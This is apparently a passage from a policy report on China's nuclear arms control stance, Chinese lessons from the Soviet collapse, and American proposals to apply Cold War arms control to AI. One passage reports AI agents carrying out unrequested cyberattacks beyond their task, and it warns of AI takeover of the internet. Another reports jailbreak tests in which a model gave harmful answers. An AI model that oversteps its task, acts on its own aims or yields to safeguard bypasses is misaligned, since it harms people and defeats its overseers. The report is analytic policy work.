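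This explanation is too flexible because it could justify almost any number. It fits a force of 620, 1,000 or 3,000, depending on what one assumes about American defences and detection.

Tong Zhao, the Carnegie specialist, puts more weight on politics. He has argued that Chinese leaders see a large arsenal as a way to make Washington accept China's rise and treat it with more respect. This would explain why the build-up puzzles many Chinese nuclear experts, who would presumably understand it if it were based on a calculation about survival. China's military parade of September 2025, which displayed several nuclear missile systems for the first time, is consistent with his argument, but a government concerned only with survival might hold the same parade, because a deterrent works only if the rival knows about it. Zhao's argument depends on what Xi thinks, and outsiders have very little direct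 evidence about that.

Taiwan is another possible motive. If the United States were losing a conventional war over the island, it might threaten to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese force that could certainly retaliate would make this threat less believable, without China having to give up its no-first-use pledge. Some American analysts fear that China would go further and use nuclear threats to keep the United States out of the war, as Russia has used them to limit Western involvement in Ukraine. China was already building the silo fields before Russia's invasion in February 2022, so the war in Ukraine can at most have strengthened an existing plan. The suspension of talks in 2024 shows how much Taiwan matters to Beijing but does not explain why Beijing wants more warheads.

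The desire for a force that could survive an attack probably best explains why China began the build-up, since its earlier force was weak and its experts had worried about American defences for decades. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the build-up's speed and scale. The motives are also hard to separate, because a force that can survive an attack would also bring China status and help it in a war over Taiwan.

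An American offer to limit missile defences would help to tell these two motives apart, because it should matter much more to China if it mainly wants its weapons to survive than if it mainly wants status. Washington has shown little interest in making one. Billingslea told the Senate in July 2020 that the United States would not restrict its missile defence options in any arms control negotiations with Russia.

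### Would a larger arsenal bring China to the table?

China's argument that its arsenal is too small for three-way talks is getting weaker. The American arsenal was at least 16 times as large as China's in 2020 and about eight times as large in January 2026. If China reached 1,000 warheads while the American total stayed the same, the ratio would be about five to one. Comparing usable stockpiles, SIPRI says that even with more than 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia. That is still a large gap, but China already has more warheads than Britain and France combined, and it can hardly say that it has far fewer missile launchers than the United States.

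China also has reasons for refusing that do not depend on the size of its arsenal. The Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'* quotes the spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said in August 2025 that the security environments and nuclear policies of China and the US were "totally different", and cited China's no-first-use policy. China could still make this argument if it had 3,000 warheads. If officials rely more on policy and less on numbers as the arsenal grows, that would suggest that its size was never their main reason for refusing.

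The more hopeful view is that China will negotiate once it has something to bargain with, as the Soviet Union did when it agreed to limits after reaching rough parity with the United States. Wu expects a more secure nuclear force to make China more willing to reduce risks, and Rust argues that the chance for talks may be opening. But Rust does not expect China ever to deploy 1,550 warheads and thinks a three-way treaty makes little sense. On this view, a stronger China would discuss hotlines and launch notices long before it discussed numbers of weapons.

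Sean King, a consultant whom Feng quotes, says, "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer." China has an incentive to wait, because each year it adds warheads improves the terms it could get. A freeze today would hold it at 620 warheads against about 3,700 usable American ones, while a freeze in 2030 might hold it at 1,000.

Waiting is also risky for China, because the United States can deploy additional warheads much faster than China can build new ones. The United States has roughly 2,150 usable warheads beyond the 1,550 that New START allowed it to deploy. Some of these are short-range weapons, and others would need launchers that may not be available, but the reserve is more than three times the size of China's whole arsenal. SIPRI reports that American advocates of deploying more warheads already cite China's build-up as the reason. Building several hundred more warheads could therefore leave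 China facing more deployed American warheads than before.

Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. China would benefit because the freeze would prevent a rapid American build-up, which New START no longer does. But the freeze would also preserve the American lead, stop China's own build-up and place no limit on missile defence. By the reasoning it has used since the 1960s, China would have to refuse unless the United States also made cuts, as in the offer that Trump described.

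The dialogue promised in Shenzhen avoids this problem because it does not concern numbers. Plesch and Galileo suggest that Washington and Beijing begin by notifying each other of missile launches and agreeing not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. China already exchanges launch notices with Russia. If China refused the same arrangement with the United States now that it has twice as many warheads as in 2020, that would be evidence against Wu's prediction that a stronger China will be more willing to reduce risks.

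## Chinese lessons from the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union signed START in July 1991 and dissolved that December, when it still had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Chinese researchers have studied its collapse ever since and have drawn three lessons that bear on arms control: that an arms race can exhaust the weaker economy, that Gorbachev's concessions to the West did not make the country more secure, and that the Soviet Communist Party failed politically and its military strength made little difference. These lessons imply different policies, and the third has the most influence in Beijing today.

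### Three decades of research

In 1996 Jiang Zemin, then China's president, called for thorough research into the deeper causes of the Soviet collapse. Zuo writes in *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union* that this led to a series of conferences in Shanghai, the first of which drew more than 40 historians in November 1997. Waldron (2009) writes in *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure* that in 2000 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, set up one group to study the Soviet party and another to study the Soviet state.

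The American political scientist David Shambaugh later sorted the party's findings into categories. The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022) counts 17 political lessons in his list, 15 social, 14 economic and 6 international. (These add up to 52, although the article gives the total as 44.) The party blamed the West in only two of the international lessons. The other four were Moscow's own mistakes: the arms race, expansionism, chauvinism and the domination of client states. In this account, the arms race was a minor cause of the collapse.

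The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of Shambaugh's work adds that Chinese analysts thought the Soviet party had been decaying since Stalin's time. They believed Gorbachev was right that reform was needed but wrong to change the political system and the economy at the same time.

Official accounts soon became much narrower. In 2006 CASS produced an eight-part documentary, which the party told its members across the country to watch. Chinascope's *Preparing For Danger In Times Of Safety*, a translation of the script, quotes Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, as blaming the collapse partly on "Khrushchev throwing away Stalin's knife" and on Gorbachev's betrayal of Marxism-Leninism. Waldron considers the series the most authoritative official analysis up to 2009. It praised Stalin's rule as prosperous and held that the Soviet system was fundamentally sound even in the late 1980s, but that the Soviet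 party had stopped insisting on its right to rule alone.

Zuo writes that Chinese scholars had divided into two camps by 2011. Specialists on the Soviet Union mostly blamed its rigid system, which the party had failed to reform, while Marxist theorists mostly blamed Gorbachev. The theorists had more influence on the public, and research by the specialists has slowed since 2014, with four volumes of a planned nine-volume Soviet history still unfinished. Zuo has reason to regret the change, as a specialist herself and the author of one of the published volumes. But Martin Dimitrov, an American political scientist, describes the same shift in *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues). He thinks it reflects the party's current anxieties more than any new evidence about the Soviet Union.

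### Xi Jinping's explanation

Xi gave his own explanation of the collapse in an internal speech in December 2012, a month after he became party leader. The journalist Gao Yu published extracts, and The Diplomat's *China's Soviet Lessons* (2013) notes that the New York Times independently confirmed the quotations. China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013) translates Xi as saying that the Soviet party had lost control of the army, so the few officials who seized Gorbachev in August 1991 to try to save the Soviet Union lacked the means to hold power. He also said that "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist".

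In a January 2013 speech to members of the Central Committee, Xi gave more weight to ideology. The party journal Qiushi published a version six years later, translated into English as Xi (2019), *Regarding the Construction of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*. Xi blamed the Soviet collapse on "historical nihilism", the Chinese Communist Party's term for accounts of history that contradict its own. He argued that the rejection of Lenin, Stalin and the Soviet past had led people to doubt the Soviet party, and that its local branches then stopped working. Ji (2017), *Lessons from the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, by a senior official of the Chinese party's translation office, develops the same argument and blames the Soviet ruling elite for repudiating its own heritage.

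ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* quotes Xi as saying that the Soviet party took power with 200,000 members, defeated Hitler with 2 million and lost power with nearly 20 million. In January 2021 he put more weight on institutions, saying the party had become a privileged bureaucratic group cut off from the people. But the documentary that local officials had to watch later that year again presented historical nihilism as the main cause of the collapse.

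The only military failure Xi mentions is the party's loss of control over its soldiers. No one in these remarks blames the arms race or American military spending.

### The exhaustion argument

When two countries spend the same amount on weapons, the one with the smaller economy spends a larger share of its output. A country with an economy half the size of its rival's has to spend 12 per cent of its output to match the rival's 6 per cent. That leaves less for investment, so its economy may grow more slowly and the burden may increase further. By this argument, a weaker country should refuse to match its rival and put economic growth first, as China did under Deng.

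In the 1990s, Chinese scholars studied the strain that military spending had put on the Soviet Union, but Dimitrov says they no longer do this kind of research. *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party* lists four threats to one-party rule that the party identified after 1989: economic stagnation, social and economic discontent, ideological subversion and political pluralism. Arms racing is not among them, but it could contribute to the first two.

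Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet Union, but its exact size is unknown because Soviet prices did not reliably reflect real costs. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, after finding that Soviet weapons cost much more to make than it had assumed. Its estimates for the 1980s were higher still, at about 15–17 per cent. The CIA made the 1976 revision because Soviet industry was less efficient than it had thought, not because the Soviet Union had more missiles. This supports the Chinese specialists who blame the economic system more than the arms race.

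China spends a far smaller share of its GDP on its military than the Soviet Union did. SIPRI estimates that the share was about 1.7 per cent in 2024. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be less than a third of the CIA's 1976 estimate for the Soviet Union. China could therefore pay for a much larger nuclear force without approaching the Soviet burden, so it has little reason to stop its present build-up for fear of economic exhaustion.

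### What the Soviet Union spent on answering Star Wars

The best-known version of the exhaustion argument is about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that Reagan announced in March 1983 and critics called "Star Wars". On this view, Moscow made concessions and eventually accepted defeat because it realised it could not afford to compete with SDI.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the Russian-born arms control researcher Pavel Podvig tests this account against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet leadership on the defence industry. He finds that the planned Soviet response to SDI looked enormous, but few of its projects were new. On 15 July 1985 the government approved two large packages, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The most expensive projects, such as the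 missile defence of Moscow and a heavy space launcher, had begun long before SDI, and the defence industry probably included them to secure their funding. Most of the others never got beyond paper research.

A space laser called Skif shows how quickly the commitment faded. The project dated from 1976. The 1985 decision ordered a launch as early as 1986, even though the laser was not ready and the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. By early 1987 Soviet leaders were more interested in an arms control agreement, and officials cancelled the experiments on board that resembled weapons tests. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

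Moscow had meanwhile found a cheaper way to counter an American missile shield. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1987 the military and the defence industry presented plans to get missiles past a future shield. They proposed engines that burned for less time, materials that absorbed a laser's heat, decoys, and interceptors that could destroy American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology. The Soviet Union never deployed most of them, keeping them in reserve in case arms control failed.

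Podvig concludes that the Soviet response to SDI probably did not measurably strain the economy. He accepts that military spending as a whole was a heavy burden and worried Soviet leaders. But in the documents he studied, moving resources to civilian use became a prominent subject only around 1988, after Moscow had made its main decisions about SDI.

In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, says he always felt that the programme had played some role in the Soviet Union's dissolution. Podvig's evidence does not exclude this, since a programme can influence leaders without costing them much. His papers also describe projects and decisions and are not a full set of accounts. But they are much better evidence about spending than Yonas's recollections, and they leave little support for the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union.

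They also show that the Soviet Union did risk overspending. Its defence industry used SDI to promote its own projects, and political leaders were not confident they could control the industry. If the American programme had gone further and the arms talks had failed, the industry might have obtained much more money. A country in this position needs honest technical advice and firm control over its own weapons laboratories at least as much as an agreement with its rival.

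### The judgement on Gorbachev's concessions

Li Shenming, a former vice president of CASS, is one of the official account's main authors. In *The Fundamental Reasons, Lessons, and Insights of the Fall*, he attacks Gorbachev's "new thinking" in foreign policy, which put the interests of all humanity above class struggle. He says Gorbachev "even sold the core interests of the Soviet Union" to win Western trust, and lost both the party and the state as a result. He concludes that a socialist country must not make unprincipled concessions under pressure. He allows it to adjust its policies in favour of peace, so his argument does not rule out every agreement.

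Li also criticises Khrushchev and Brezhnev, who negotiated the earlier treaties. He argues that they misunderstood the West when they proposed peaceful coexistence, and that they wanted to dominate the world jointly with Washington. The second charge resembles what Beijing said about the 1963 test ban.

Li does not name a treaty in his passage on new thinking, but the INF Treaty of 1987 would suit his argument. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. Moscow also signed without the limits on SDI that it had demanded at the Reykjavik summit a year earlier. At that summit, it had withdrawn its offers of deep cuts because Reagan would not accept those limits.

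However, the treaty benefited Moscow militarily by removing American missiles in Europe that could have struck Soviet territory at very short notice, a threat Soviet leaders took extremely seriously. Podvig attributes the change of position on SDI mainly to the new countermeasures, which made Soviet leaders confident that their missiles would get through. Changing position for that reason did not require much trust in the West.

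Li might reply that the Soviet Union still collapsed four years later, but the causes were internal and no missile treaty could have prevented it. He judges Gorbachev's diplomacy by whether the party survived, which is not the purpose of arms control. This weakens his history, though it may not matter much to leaders in Beijing, who also put the party's survival first.

Jie Li argues in *Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse of the Soviet Union* that most Chinese academic articles about the Soviet Union were not favourable to Gorbachev even in his first years. Some Chinese suspicion of him therefore predates the collapse. But Chinese opinion was more mixed than Li's account suggests. Waldron found fairly optimistic coverage of Gorbachev in the official magazine *Beijing Review* until 1988.

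The Chinese policies that this lesson seems to explain also predate it. Beijing was already demanding that the superpowers disarm first when Gorbachev was still a provincial official. China joined the NPT and signed the test ban within five years of the Soviet collapse, so its leaders clearly did not conclude at the time that arms control concessions were fatal. Li's lesson may strengthen China's existing reluctance, or give officials a respectable reason for it, but did not create that reluctance.

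### The political explanation

Both Chinese camps agree that the Soviet Union's decisive failure was internal. Zuo cites a 2011 book by Han Kedi, who argued that American policy toward the Soviet Union had been consistent for decades and so could not be the main reason the country collapsed. Washington took advantage of Soviet crises but did not cause most of them. The same reasoning applies to the arms race, which had also gone on for decades before the collapse.

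The two camps recommend different remedies. Those who blame the Soviet system want the party to reform itself. In the mid-2000s Zeng Qinghong, a senior leader who had sponsored the party's study of the collapse, supported more consultation with the public. Some townships also experimented with competitive elections. Those who blame a loss of belief want tighter control over history teaching, the media and the army. Xi has mostly followed their advice, and since 2018 it has been illegal to defame revolutionary heroes and martyrs.

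The political explanation gives China no particular reason to accept or refuse an arms control treaty. If the party's survival depends on its own discipline, an agreement on missiles can neither save nor destroy it. But the ideological version affects the experts who would have to prepare such an agreement, because they need regular contact with foreigners. Li warns of a "fifth column" that spread Western values inside the Soviet leadership, and of Western attempts to infiltrate China through cultural and economic exchange.

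Such contacts were useful to the Soviet Union. Velikhov also led a group of scientists who worked closely with Americans on public studies of SDI, and Podvig is almost certain that the commission's internal report reached very similar conclusions. The scientists could not stop the 1985 packages, but their technical case was later part of the reason Moscow chose cheap countermeasures. If China treats similar contacts as infiltration, it may find it harder to tell which American programmes it can safely ignore.

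### Is AI spending a new Star Wars?

The exhaustion argument could easily apply to AI. The United States might announce vast spending, or claim that it will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. China would then ruin itself trying to keep up. The obvious example is Stargate, a plan President Trump announced in January 2025 for OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in data centres and other AI infrastructure.

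A brief search in Chinese and English found no Chinese writer who calls this a new Star Wars meant to trap China. The search was too limited to show that the argument is rare, and people may well make it elsewhere, for example on social media or in internal reports.

The closest match in Chinese is *AI的5000亿美元* (Wolfenstein, 2025), which a German consultant posted on a marketing blog days after the Stargate announcement. It compares Stargate with SDI at length, but as a warning to Americans. Wolfenstein thinks Stargate may fail as SDI did, because its promoters promise too much. He does not suggest that it is a trap for anyone else.

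Chinese commentary from the same months treats Stargate as a risky American project or a challenge China has to meet. Zhu Shuai, writing in the Chinese edition of Global Times, called it a $500 billion "gamble" that could intensify global competition and lead to more restrictions on technology. Li and Yang (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studied the project for China's science ministry in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*. They saw it as an attempt to consolidate American technological supremacy and recommended that China spend more on research, attract talent from abroad and help write international rules.

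Li and Yang's advice is the opposite of what the exhaustion argument recommends. It is closer to what the Soviet defence industry did in 1985, when it used an American programme to ask for more money, although Li and Yang may also be right that China needs the research. Their advice fits another part of the official history, the 2006 documentary's concession that the Soviet Union had failed to keep up with the revolution in electronics and information technology in the 1960s. A Chinese planner who remembers that failure will worry more about spending too little on AI than too much.

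The comparison with SDI is also weakened by AI's commercial uses. Companies can sell AI services and use them to raise productivity, whereas space lasers had no commercial market. Li Shenming himself writes that computers and the internet, which Americans first developed for military competition, later helped their economy grow. If AI investment pays for itself, China will not ruin itself by matching it, and if it does not, the United States has more to lose because it has committed more money.

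Other Chinese experts reject the idea of a race altogether. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that a Chinese AI specialist at a meeting in Tokyo gave a very different account from the American story of a desperate contest for superintelligence. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, draws its Cold War lesson not from the Soviet collapse but from the hotlines and arms control that Washington and Moscow set up at the height of their rivalry. It recommends small practical steps to build trust between the United States and China. It also criticises talk of a race for making any cooperation look like a concession, which is how Li Shenming describes Gorbachev's diplomacy.

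## American proposals to apply the Cold War model to AI

Americans looking for guidance on AI usually turn to Cold War treaties and hotlines, but they disagree about what to copy. Some want the US and Chinese governments to communicate better. Others want common rules for testing and protecting AI models, or limits on how fast the models' capabilities improve. Such limits would need inspection, which is the weakest part of most proposals.

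### Talks between the two governments

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison proposed starting modestly, with a private meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them, modelled on Track 2 dialogue (talks between experts who do not speak for their governments). Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI programmes would follow, leading to an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

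China would have to talk frankly and restrain its own companies. The United States would do most of the other early work. Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission of former leaders to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests of new models for extreme risks before release.

By their account, Washington and Moscow created the NPT because both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Their proposal gives China the role the Soviet Union had in that partnership, which Beijing had denounced for more than two decades.

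Kissinger and Allison reject an AI pause and a global controlling body, arguing that no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. The agency they propose, modelled on the IAEA, could run into the same problem. The IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear powers only where they volunteer, so a close copy would mostly inspect countries other than the United States and China. Kissinger and Allison do not say whether they want the two countries to be exempt in this way.

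Later proposals for talks are more specific. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, by Bill Bishop of the newsletter Sinocism, recommends quarterly meetings in a neutral country, led by US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. The talks would cover topics such as nuclear command, biological risks and notification of AI incidents, and neither country would have to stop competing in technology. Bishop drafted the proposal with an AI model and doubts that it is politically feasible.

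Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses as its model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 agreement between the United States and China to consult on safety at sea. The precedent is not very encouraging, since the agreement did not bring a quick Chinese answer after the aircraft collision of 2001.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that dialogues and incident channels are risk reduction rather than arms control, because they don't limit anyone's AI development or include verification. That also makes them the easiest proposals to carry out.

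### Rules for testing and safeguards

During the Cold War, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This included permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. Good locks on Soviet weapons would make the United States safer without making those weapons more powerful.

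In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose applying this Cold War precedent to AI. They cite US government research which found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When tested with standard techniques for getting around safety controls, it gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American systems. Anyone can download the model, so its weaknesses also endanger people outside China.

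These proposals would have the United States and China share how to run a safety test but keep its contents secret. One such test measures whether an AI model helps people make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than they could using only published literature. The two countries could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for the compound without revealing how their experts got the model to help. They could also compare filters and usage restrictions that work from outside a model, but would not discuss anything that required access to its inner workings.

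This would require the United States to share methods with a rival. Knight and Singer ask China to expand its testing capacity and to look beyond its traditional concern with politically sensitive content. They also want researchers close to the Chinese government to join the talks, because they think diplomats and technical experts talked past each other at the first official meeting in 2024.

Shared testing methods would help if Chinese companies do not know how to test their models well, but much less if they know how and have little reason to fix what they find. Knight and Singer report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models for extreme risks in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. China can therefore already do some of this testing, and weak incentives may be the larger problem.

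Their more encouraging precedent is gene editing. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China punished him and outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind. Many of its rules now match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. No treaty required this, but editing embryos gave China no military advantage, so China lost little by adopting the new rules.

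Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than in the locks on nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours the precedent but warns against advancing China's AI in the course of making it safer. The Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Washington should want even its adversaries to adopt it. The rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety or capability precisely enough to apply it in close cases.

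### Limits on the pace of development

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow the improvement of the models themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

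Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

His plan has three steps:

- Every company that builds frontier models gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
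- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

For the third step, Amodei sets out four levels of agreement with China, according to Aditya Sinha's opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. From lowest to highest, they are a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. He models the speed limit on the SALT agreements. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

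Amodei also wants to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling, and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his condition that any American slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China.

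That condition determines how much time the United States can gain without China. If American companies are six months ahead, they can slow down by six months before Chinese companies catch up. To gain a year or two, they need another 6 to 18 months, either from a longer lead or from a Chinese slowdown. Someone also has to measure the lead. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a country can be ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and that a lead can disappear with the next model release.

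Amodei wants the United States to extend its lead and China to slow down, mostly in that order. According to The Indian Express, he thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later. SALT is an odd model for this because those talks began after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity, while Amodei wants the United States to be further ahead when serious bargaining starts. His order is closer to that of the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system worked.

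The timing is also awkward, because three to five years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning. He would try narrower agreements first and says the steps need not come strictly in order. But the agreement with China that would deal most directly with recursive self-improvement might still come after the danger has arrived.

By November, Amodei was proposing speed limits in American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still supported coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show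 China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's sequence resembles China's demand in nuclear disarmament that the strongest side act first. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects China to reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but concludes that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal.

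### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on threats more than agreement. If one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference and cyberattacks, then bomb the data centres if those failed. Knowing this, each government would hesitate to try to build such AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

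China and the United States would each have to accept that the other could disable its most advanced AI projects. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends making this threat more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and stating clearly which actions would provoke which responses. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists, much as governments guard nuclear material.

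The comparison with mutual assured destruction is loose, because under this strategy a state threatens to attack a rival to stop it from building something, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. The closer precedent is the Kennedy administration's 1963 study of strikes on China's nuclear sites, except that China could now make the same threat. The strategy also depends on each side knowing how far the other has got, and a government that guessed wrong might bomb a data centre that posed no special danger.

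### The proposers' own doubts

The Americans who propose this model know that AI is a poor match for nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, sees "some merit" in the analogy but lists five differences in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He shares the earlier writers' worries about counting, civilian uses and private developers. He adds that the threats come from terrorists and from AI systems that pursue their own aims, as well as from states, and that nobody knows how capable the technology will become. He still wants the governments to start talking immediately, even modestly, because the nuclear agreements took years to devise and had to be maintained for decades.

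To address private development of AI, Kissinger and Allison propose mandatory national safeguards. Amodei proposes that companies set standards together until legislation is in place. Both proposals concern American companies, and neither includes a way for Washington to influence Chinese ones.

Copying is harder to deal with because the two governments cannot recall a model once a company has published it for download. Amodei's measures against theft and distillation would protect only models that companies have kept private. McNamara thinks a moral taboo on dangerous AI would be weaker than the nuclear one because AI is easier to reproduce, and proposes reinforcing the taboo with licences and verification.

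The greatest difficulty with any limit on AI capability is counting what is limited. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The New Indian Express article points out that SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. If governments followed that precedent, the speed limit would be among the last measures they tried.

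Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is the most developed answer to the problem of verification. The evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops inside an AI company, and could check whether it trains its models as it claims to. Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei takes the idea from banking rather than arms control. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the regulator, these evaluators would be invited by the company, which would keep a narrow power to redact. Under an agreement with China, the evaluators in each country's laboratories would also need the other government's trust, and their presence would be much more intrusive than photographing missile silos from space.

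Others think better technology has to come before an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop ways of verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other, and to extend its lead to gain more leverage. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and expect no treaty on the present course. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that the two presidents will negotiate only after an AI disaster kills many people, and say that nobody could yet confirm a Chinese pause. Jeremie Harris also rules out a treaty because the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, would have to ratify it.

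### Which proposals assume two equals

The proposals differ most in how they see China's position.

| Proposal | Model | What it would regulate | Position of the two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | Summits, Track 2 dialogue, the IAEA | Communication, later inspection | The only two AI superpowers, though China lags in chips |
| Bishop | US–China talks of 2024 | Communication | Equal standing, each vulnerable to the same risks |
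| Koh | US–China maritime consultations | Communication | Equality not needed |
| Knight and Singer | Sharing of nuclear safety technology | Conduct | United States ahead in safety |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mutual assured destruction | Capability, by threat | Each able to sabotage the other |
| Amodei | SALT, banking supervision | Capability and inspection | United States ahead, with a growing lead |
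| Lifland | Negotiated slowdown | Capability | United States ahead but stops first |

A hotline or a shared testing method can work between unequal countries because an AI accident could hurt both, whichever is ahead. But under a speed limit, if both countries improved their models at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead, and Amodei wants that gap to be wider before the limit begins. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests copying another part of SALT and starting from dangers that both sides recognise. That would make it easier to invite China to talks, but the negotiators would still have to decide whether the limit should let China catch up.

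## How Chinese officials and analysts answer these proposals

Most Chinese officials and analysts who discuss these proposals want the United States and China to talk about AI. They object to Americans writing the rules alone, to the export controls that come with the rules, and in some cases to copying the US–Soviet bargain at all. Beijing used to make many of the same objections to nuclear treaties, but some concern features of AI that nuclear weapons never had.

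### The Foreign Ministry on slowing down

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it that weekend. On Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

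The English version of Guo's remarks seems to dismiss the warnings about AI. His Chinese words, as the Hong Kong news service ET Net reported them, were closer to "spreading various threat narratives". Amodei had described two threats, one from AI itself and one from China if it sped up AI development while America slowed down, and Guo could have meant either.

His answer the next day suggests he mainly meant the second. A Bloomberg journalist had asked him to explain his remarks and how China assessed risks such as AI-made biological weapons, the Chinese news site Guancha reports. Guo said it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

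Guo's objection was about who should decide. People's Daily's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions. He wanted all countries to build a framework, with the United Nations in the main role. This repeats China's old preference for nuclear agreements among many states. The reference to an enterprise is new, because no company had proposed the terms of the 1963 test ban. President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown that Sunday, so Guo had no American government offer to accept or refuse.

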